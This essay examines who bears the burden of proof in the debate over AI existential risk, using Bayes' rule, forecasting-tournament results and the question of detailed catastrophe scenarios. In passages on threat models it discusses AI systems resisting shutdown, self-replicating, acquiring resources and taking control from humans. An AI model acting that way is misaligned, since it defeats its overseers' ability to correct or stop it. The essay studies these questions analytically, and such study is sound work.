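# Who bears the burden of proof on AI existential risk, and how to choose a default when a far more capable agent may appear

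## What the dispute is about, and three meanings of "burden of proof"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People concerned about this risk put the probability of such a catastrophe high, while sceptics put it very low. Before they get to the evidence, the two camps often disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Each tends to assign it to the other, so that its own view stands if nobody proves anything.

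Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the best-known sceptics, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He wrote that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that the idea that it might decide to kill humanity is a category error. He then put the sceptics' demand to people who worry about AI risk: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He wrote that they mostly reply that he cannot prove it won't happen. The analyst Ben Thompson asked him what could change his mind in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published the same month. Andreessen's examples were an AI that builds its own chip plants or fusion generator, and an AI that hires a hitman to kill him.

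That December, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the opposite demand to the United States Senate. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued that developers should have to show regulators rigorously, before release, that their systems are safe. He pointed out that nuclear power, aviation and medicines already work this way. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, also put the burden on the companies, and added that merely probabilistic confidence in control is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Other concerned writers reject this stricter standard. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, answers no, because any proof about an AI's behaviour could rest on a mistaken picture of how the world works.

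Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, which is narrower than the definition above. They also distinguish two routes to disaster. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by making a pathogen. Andreessen partly accepts this route, since he agrees that AI will help bad people do bad things.

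The dispute is over the other route, and a sceptic can doubt any of its steps. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. A system that can improve itself may surpass human ability quickly. When people try to correct such a system or switch it off, it resists and succeeds because it is more capable than they are.

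The two sides rarely disagree about the present state of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used an ensemble of language models to extract the chains of premises behind opinions that guests voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the opposing chains conflicted mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the Nautilus essay, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. Still, if present facts are mostly common ground, neither side can settle the argument by citing them,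 and it matters a good deal which side prevails while the argument remains unsettled.

### A duty, a prior and a default

Even lawyers have no single notion of the burden of proof. Some distinguish two types and others three, according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), and the model in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) has five, which rest on four different standards of proof. In the argument about AI, people slide between three meanings:

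- a duty in a dialogue: who must give reasons next;
- a prior: the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion;
- a default action: what people do while the question remains unsettled.

The dialogue duty falls on anyone who asserts something and wants others to accept it. The philosopher Douglas Walton studied it in *Burden of Proof* as part of the rules of persuasive dialogue, alongside the legal burden. The duty applies to "AI will kill everyone" and equally to "AI will not destroy the world", which is how Andreessen opens his essay. He does give reasons, chiefly that evolution bred living things for conflict and nobody has bred software that way. But when Thompson asked whether he worried about being wrong, part of his answer was "I'm not the doomsayer". Predicting that AI will go well is also a forecast, and anyone who makes it owes reasons when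 asked.

There is weak evidence that people worried about AI feel this duty more. In the podcast data of Koçak and colleagues, pessimistic conclusions (on all AI topics, not only extinction) rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. They suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The gap is small, and having more premises doesn't necessarily make an argument better.

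A prior is different, because a person can have one without talking to anybody, but the two are connected. Someone who reports a unicorn in the street owes more explanation than someone who reports a dog, because listeners start with a much lower probability for unicorns. So "the burden of proof is on you" often means "I think your claim is very improbable to begin with". Used that way, it expresses a substantive opinion, which the person who holds it should be ready to defend.

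The default action is where most of the confusion comes in, and the criminal trial shows why. If the prosecution proves nothing, the defendant goes free. It doesn't follow that the defendant is probably innocent. Suppose the jurors regard convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and write $p$ for the probability of guilt. Convicting carries an expected loss of $10(1-p)$ and acquitting an expected loss of $p$. Conviction is then the better choice only if

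$$p > \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, even if every juror believes he did it, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for conviction would drop to 50% and the same jury should convict. The evidence and the probability of guilt are the same in both cases, and only the relative harm of the two mistakes differs, so the presumption of innocence doesn't indicate how probable guilt is.

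Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, build on this difference. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". In a critical discussion, people often only want to raise or lower their degree of belief, in which case passing a particular threshold may not matter. The 2010 paper on everyday argumentation replies that the legal model is still useful outside court, because everyday burdens are similar in structure to legal ones, though not identical. Both points seem right for AI. The dispute is about both what to believe and what governments and companies should do, and an answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

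People often carry the burden of proof from one meaning over to another. In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen complains that people concerned about AI risk offer only speculation, and concludes that nobody should make real decisions on that basis. But building the systems is also a real decision. Those concerned can make the reverse mistake of treating a rule about release as evidence of danger. Russell's proposal is such a rule, and a regulator who keeps an untested drug off the market has not concluded that the drug kills people. Someone who wants developers to prove safety first might think catastrophe quite unlikely but far worse than a delay.

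Andreessen does have the right kind of argument for choosing the default action. He told Thompson that if people had applied the precautionary principle (no deployment without positive proof of safety) to fire, the wheel or microchips, the world would be much poorer and child mortality far higher. This is a claim about the harm excessive caution does, and the threshold depends on such harms. It does not support the separate claim that the danger is improbable.

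### Bayes' rule and extraordinary claims

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should move a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance for the claim against four chances against it. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The odds after the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

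Two people can see the same evidence for a claim, agree on how strong it is, and make no mistakes, yet one can still think the claim is probably false while the other is nearly certain it is true. This can happen when they start with different odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, which is strong by any ordinary standard, multiplies the odds by 100. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 ends with odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 ends with odds of 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

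The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct if it is read purely as a rule about priors. The less probable a claim was at the outset, the stronger the evidence must be to reach the same final confidence. To reach even odds, the person who started at 1 to 1,000 needs a likelihood ratio of 1,000, whereas the person who started at 1 to 4 needs only 4. But the maxim doesn't determine which claim is extraordinary, so a sceptic and a concerned person can both apply it correctly and still disagree. The sceptic finds the prediction of extinction extraordinary because many past technologies frightened people and did not end the world. To the concerned person, it would be extraordinary for people to stay in charge of an agent more capable than any human.

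The disagreement is usually about which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases from which somebody takes a base rate. Someone who classes vaccines as "foreign substances that people inject into their bodies" will start out more suspicious of a new one than someone who classes them as "treatments that passed large trials". AI could be classed with new technologies, predictions of the end of the world, or encounters between a more and a less capable species, and none of these is obviously the right choice. That's a good reason to say "my prior is low, because I count AI as one more technology" instead of "the burden of proof is on you". The other person can then dispute that reasoning, whereas telling them they bear the burden of proof mainly stops the conversation.

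A drawback of replacing the burden of proof with priors is that each side can keep its own prior, whereas talk of a burden at least implies that some starting points are unreasonable. Bayes' rule doesn't help here, because it takes the prior as given. It also takes the likelihood ratio as given, and the two sides may disagree about the 100 in the example because it depends on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Longer discussion may not be enough to resolve the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views of AI risk went through months of structured exchange and converged very little.

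### What follows from a lack of proof

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls a common misuse of the burden of proof "vulgopopperianism", after Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. Popper's stock example has a real asymmetry. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. A vulgopopperian, in Häggström's sense, knows a little Popper and likes that asymmetry. Given any two competing hypotheses, he finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden on the one he dislikes, and he takes his favourite as true until somebody conclusively proves the other.

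Häggström considered two hypotheses, that superintelligence is out of reach of human technology before 2100 and that it is within reach if progress continues. Two colleagues in Gothenburg treated the first as established until someone builds such a system, and dismissed all evidence for the second as showing "mere logical possibility". Häggström replied that an opposite vulgopopperian could insist that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, perhaps a theorem that no search could find the right design in reasonable time. Until somebody exhibits the obstacle, everyone must assume that superintelligence is coming. Häggström considers both positions equally arbitrary and wants people to weigh the two hypotheses on the same terms.

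One of the colleagues objected that nobody loses sleep over the chance that the particle collider at CERN will make a black hole that swallows the Earth. The objection is reasonable, since people can't investigate every lurid possibility before getting on with their work. Häggström replied that physicists had examined the collider case in detail and given strong arguments that the probability is tiny, and that no comparable analysis exists for AI. If he is right, reassurance about the collider rests on more analysis than reassurance about AI does, but this doesn't show that the AI risk is large.

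A related confusion is to count "there is no proof" as a reason against a claim, when it only describes the state of the arguments. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 1% likely, then hears a muddled argument for it and learns nothing. She should still think it about 1% likely. Her reason for disbelief is the low prior she already had, and she should be able to say where it came from. The same applies in the other direction. When people worried about AI risk tell Andreessen "you can't prove it won't happen", they are only commenting on his arguments, and he is right to be unimpressed.

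Missing evidence does sometimes count against a claim, though. Textbooks have treated the argument from ignorance ("nobody has shown it, so it is false") as a fallacy since John Locke, yet scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results, as Hatice Bayindir and co-authors at Cardiff University point out. They tested a Bayesian explanation in experiments, and *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops it into a general theory in which such arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. They are stronger when the claim, if true, would probably have produced evidence by now. If the odds again start at 1 to 4, and a true claim would have produced evidence by now half the time and a false one never, then finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%. If a true claim would have produced evidence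 only one time in twenty, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only to about 19%. So a sceptic who relies on the absence of proof has to argue that the danger, if real, would already be visible, and that claim about how AI systems develop needs its own support.

### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

Both camps call themselves cautious, but the word covers two different policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. Planners estimating revenue conservatively assume that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross. Engineers designing the bridge conservatively assume that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both face the same uncertainty about traffic, but the planners are guarding against promising too much revenue and the engineers against the bridge falling down.

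A conservative prediction about AI is that its effects will be modest and familiar, while a conservative decision is one that turns out tolerably even if the effects are enormous. Someone can sincerely predict modest effects and still have no reason to build AI as though that prediction were certain. Similarly, an engineer who doubts that a bridge will carry heavy traffic still needs to work out how much load it can bear.

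Andreessen presents his own view as the humble one. In the interview he sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, which holds that the world is complicated, people understand it poorly, and progress should come a step at a time. Thompson, who mostly agreed with him, objected that Andreessen is not at all constrained about the benefits, since he thinks AI could be the most important advance since something like fire. Andreessen answered that he expects the gains to be distributed, with engineers testing as they go and fixing problems as they emerge. This position is coherent, but its safety depends on the problems being small enough for people to survive and learn from, which is what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

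Conservative decisions also have drawbacks. A bridge that can carry tanks costs more than one that carries only cars, and an engineer can always imagine a heavier load. The jury's threshold settled this sort of trade-off only because the example included a probability and the relative harm of the two errors. The AI dispute looks more like deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Developers will still either release the next system or hold it back, even without that agreement. Some decision rules work without agreed probabilities, but anyone using them still has to judge which outcomes are worse and how much to give up to avoid them.

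## What a study of forecasters found about the two starting points

Researchers have twice tested whether the two camps have different priors only because they have never listened to each other properly. One test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

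The blogger Scott Alexander later suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. The institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023 that is relevant to that concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

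The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to give a probability above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, in which both tried to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also had assigned reading, a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. If anything, the design gave the concerned side more chances to persuade.

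### A gap of about 200 to 1

The participants forecast "existential catastrophe", defined narrowly as human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps world output below \$1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems take control and billions of people live on without any say in it would not count. One concerned participant lowered a forecast for roughly this reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover".

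The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant began at 25% and ended at 20%. In odds, the final figures are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and the ratio between them is

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0012/0.9988} \approx 208.$$

The median sceptic would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the median concerned participant's forecast. The ratio was 333 at the start, so the gap narrowed, but little of that was due to the eight weeks of argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

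The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned experts. The factor of 200 therefore doesn't measure how far apart AI experts or forecasters in general are. The figures do show that these 22 people, who were willing to spend the hours the project required, mostly kept their original views.

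That isn't unusual for such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project relied mainly on each other's arguments.

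### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement: the camps did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, and their worldviews differed on more than AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, they asked all participants for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they summarised the sceptics' arguments.

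The sceptics gave a less complete account of the concerned side's arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that survival also requires many things to go right. If the sceptics overlooked it, they missed the one argument that would put the burden of proof on people who expect safety. But the argument comes from one participant's three-word answer, so its absence from the sceptics' answers may mean very little.

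The sceptics also named precaution, which the concerned side mentioned much less, as one of the best arguments for concern. On this argument, an outcome can be bad enough to prepare for even if it is improbable. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Others described their own forecasts of well under 20% as worrying. Despite their low prior, some of these sceptics didn't think that carrying on as usual was the right default.

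### What evidence by 2030 could change

Alternatively, the camps may agree about what would be dangerous and disagree only about whether it is about to happen. In that case, their views should converge over the next few years. The organisers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change somebody's probability of catastrophe by 2100. They picked the most promising ones and asked each person how probable the event was and how probable they would consider catastrophe if it happened.

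The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then known as ARC Evals, tests such systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated that learning the answer would shrink the median pair's disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

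A tenfold increase sounds as though it should do more. But going from 0.1% to 1% covers less than one point of a gap of more than 20, and the sceptics didn't expect to make even that move. This follows from their low starting point. Let $q$ be the chance that the sceptic sees evidence that raises her to 1%, and let $r$ be what she would believe if she doesn't see it. Her present belief has to be the average of the two, weighted by how probable each is:

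$$0.1\% = q \times 1\% + (1-q) \times r.$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can't exceed 10%. Someone who is very confident that there will be no catastrophe must also be confident that no strong evidence for one will turn up. A sceptic can sincerely say "show me a demonstration and I'll change my mind" and still expect never to have to change it.

On the same numbers, the sceptics would learn little if evaluators found none of these abilities by 2030. Suppose one person held all three medians: 0.1% for catastrophe, 1% for the METR finding, and 1% for catastrophe given that finding. Bayes' rule then implies that even in a world where AI destroys humanity by 2100, she would expect evaluators to find these abilities by 2030 only about one time in ten. If they found nothing, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.91 and her belief would hardly change. The calculation is only an illustration,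 because medians from different people needn't fit together like this. Still, it suggests that the sceptics' confidence came from their prior rather than from the absence of warning signs.

The concerned side's median answer was 25% if evaluators found the abilities and about 23% if they didn't. Some concerned participants thought that finding the abilities would reduce the risk, because governments would respond or because it would show that testing catches dangerous systems in time.

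The two camps also wanted different kinds of evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics paid more attention to technologies that could kill everyone and to AI systems visibly seeking power. Each camp also expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, which meant superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not plain deference, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too.

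Some of these conditional forecasts were unstable. One question asked participants what their forecast would be if AI systems had killed people in two events by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant answered 37%. When the organisers asked a similar question and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Individual answers to the hour-long question ranged from 6% to 90%.

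Any such event is also hard to use to settle the argument, because people may picture different versions of it. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person may picture a system holding off a government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only technically meets the wording. Their conditional forecasts could then be very different even if they would react in the same way to the same actual event.

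### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps were much closer on some long-run questions, as the medians show.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World output grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
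| AI causes severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

These sceptics were as sure as the concerned group that advanced AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking this century. They gave a 30% chance that over the next thousand years it would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low wellbeing.

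That last figure covers both a longer period and a wider set of outcomes than the forecast for 2100. The question about 60% of people dying helps separate the effects of these two differences, because it keeps the 2100 deadline but doesn't require (nearly) everyone to die. On that question the gap in odds shrinks from about 208 to about 47, and on the thousand-year question it is only about 1.6. So the strict definition accounts for some of the disagreement, and time probably accounts for much of the rest, although the thousand-year question counts misery as well as death.

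The dates in the last row show when participants expected AI to dominate humans at least as much as humans dominated other species in 2023. Participants could expect this without regarding it as bad. The median sceptic expected it to happen, but about 400 years later than the median concerned participant did. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would be substantially different if the discussion were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

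The sceptics expected AI to out-think humans in nearly every useful field by 2100 but to take over as the main force in the world only in 2450, which is a little odd. They argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots are unreliable and hard to maintain, and that societies take far longer to adopt a technology than its inventors expect. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap as a topic for more research. It matters for the burden of proof because a sceptic who relies on slow arrival has not yet given a reason to think that superintelligence would be safe once it exists. A forecast of 0.12% that depended on superintelligence not arriving by 2045 would no longer apply if it did.

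Besides speed, the two groups disagreed about whether an AI's goals would endanger people. The sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone, and that it might be indifferent to people. The concerned participants replied that an indifferent AI could still endanger people by using up the resources they live on. The organisers also asked how explosive economic growth before 2070 would affect the probability of catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would make catastrophe more probable, eight thought less and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems, and others as a sign that dangerous ones were close.

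### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at worldviews because neither misunderstanding nor forecasts for 2030 explained most of the gap. They found that both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other's claim was the extraordinary one. The sceptics' reason was that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

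The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. In their view, new technologies take decades to spread, people react when something starts to hurt them, and events rarely follow anyone's theory. One sceptic made an exception for theories with a firm basis in something like mathematics. The concerned participants started from what more intelligent species have done to others. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and these participants saw no reason why humanity should do better against AI. They also thought that base rates from ordinary technologies would be of little use for something so different. Their own starting point was still open to evidence, and one of them lowered a forecast after better understanding how often other species had gone extinct once humans arose.

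A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, distinguished between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. A sceptic lists the things that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. With four steps, each 50% likely given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 6%. A concerned person lists the things that must all happen for humanity to survive. With three steps, again at 50% each, the probability of survival is 12.5%, which leaves an 87.5% probability of extinction.

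Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and although the numbers are invented, many others would produce the same kind of disagreement. The sceptic's calculation assumes that humanity goes extinct only if every listed step happens, and the concerned person's assumes that humanity survives only if every listed safeguard holds. These are substantial claims about the world, and whoever makes each list has to defend its assumption. A long list of conditions does not by itself show which outcome is the default.

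One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary, put the burden of proof on the concerned. Nobody has built a general AI, a superintelligence or, in the reader's view, a technology deadly enough to kill everyone, so people who predict one are predicting a break with the past and need a model of why the future will be different, while a sceptic can just point to history. The reader suggested that this is why the concerned rely on long theoretical arguments, which may be the only ones available to them.

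This is a fair reason to expect more explanation from people who claim that superintelligence will come soon, but it gives less support to the claim that superintelligence would be harmless. Since nobody has ever built one, there is also no record of people living safely alongside one. And the sceptics in this study had already accepted most of the break with the past, since they gave a 90% probability to AI surpassing people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

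A second reader replied that a claim isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to argue for. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader said, and if one doesn't persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The point about motives is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is correct. How much the sceptics' refusal to change their minds should count depends on whether people who forecast short-term questions well are also good at forecasting this one.

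The worldview explanation is also the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues offer it as observations from the discussions and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project. They did not measure whether the concerned participants trust multi-step theoretical arguments in general or only those about AI. Another forum reader pointed out that trusting them only for AI might be special pleading. The researchers would like to know whether the pattern holds in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better.

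### What the forecasters' records show

The participants' beliefs date from 2023, and they were forecasting decades ahead. Most earlier research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical questions up to two years ahead, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

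Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

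This is evidence against the superforecasters' expectation of slow AI progress, which is one of the reasons for a very low forecast, but it isn't evidence that capable AI kills people. The experts' success may not come from special insight into AI. In these cases they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast \$4.50, but it actually cost \$7.50.

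Two simple rules did at least as well as the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events or slow-moving quantities, for which assuming little change tends to work. This weakens the result as evidence for starting from a slowly changing world.

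The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it can't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the forum reader's argument, which relies on the superforecasters' good records, but it doesn't give the concerned group's forecasts extra weight either. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, as do most of the cruxes from the 2023 project.

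## Whether a warning needs a detailed scenario

Sceptics often ask anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe to explain exactly how it would happen. AI systems run on computers that people own and can unplug, and it isn't obvious how one would get from there to killing everyone or taking permanent control. Concerned writers often answer that nobody can say, because the AI would be cleverer than the people guessing, but this answer can sound like an excuse to sceptics.

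A scenario is a particular sequence of events, whereas a mechanism is a reason one kind of thing tends to lead to another. A doctor can explain why untreated sepsis often kills people without predicting which organ will fail first in a particular patient. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they described a mechanism. As Michael Nielsen recounts in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), they made detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to a runaway process and an explosion. They could do this without predicting the course of a war fought with such bombs.

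### Why authors hold scenarios back

Nielsen, a scientist, worries about existential risk from superintelligence, but he uses this example to defend the sceptics. He thinks they can reasonably ask for a detailed argument instead of accepting an intuition that comes from training in a particular field. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of the hidden potential of the physical world. He also describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to give sceptics such an argument.

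If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so a detailed scenario can't show what only a superintelligence would think of. It can still provide a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence could use any route that a person can think of, unless people have blocked it. Authors therefore can't be expected to describe the best route, but this isn't a reason for them to describe none.

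Another paradox is that a sufficiently strong argument for a coming catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it, making the forecast wrong. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by describing what will happen if nobody changes course.

The last paradox is that the most direct argument would be a convincing, concrete path to extinction, but most people sensibly hesitate to work one out or publish it. Nielsen gives a precedent in a later talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025). Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Listeners had good reason to believe Taylor because he had designed real bombs. Nobody has a comparable record with superintelligence, so a listener can't tell whether an author is withholding a good scenario or doesn't have one. Withholding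 it may be responsible, but the listener shouldn't treat the silence as evidence for or against the risk.

A sceptic's failure to imagine a route isn't strong evidence either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that the bomb sounds impossible to someone who doesn't know the physics, because it works by bringing together two lumps of inert material that a person could carry. But people remember Leahy's prediction because the bomb worked, and few remember the many weapons that experts must have dismissed correctly.

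### When the end is easier to predict than the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others reply to the demand for a scenario by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Their usual example is a beginner playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. She can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

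Physics has cleaner examples. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay. But an hour is 60 half-lives, so the probability that the atom is still there after an hour is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9\times 10^{-19}.$$

Similarly, climate scientists can say useful things about 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

These examples show that requiring a complete path is too strict as a general rule. But in each case, people have a separate reason to trust the predicted outcome. Physicists learned the law of decay from enormous numbers of other atoms, and Stockfish has won a great many games. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the prediction that one would destroy humanity needs other support.

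The climate example is also weaker than it looks. Climate is an average, and averages are often easier to predict than specific events like the weather two months ahead. A forecast for 2100 depends on assumptions about emissions until then, and the same models give forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

People who can predict an outcome well can usually predict some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. Someone who forecast early in 2020 that millions would soon catch COVID-19 could also forecast roughly how many would have it a few months before that. It's fair to ask a concerned person for forecasts like these, about the quantities their theory describes, and critics who call the theory unfalsifiable are complaining that they don't get them. The concerned person needn't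 forecast everything that happens before the catastrophe. A radioactive atom is an exception, since it gives no sign that it is about to decay, but physicists can test their theory on other atoms.

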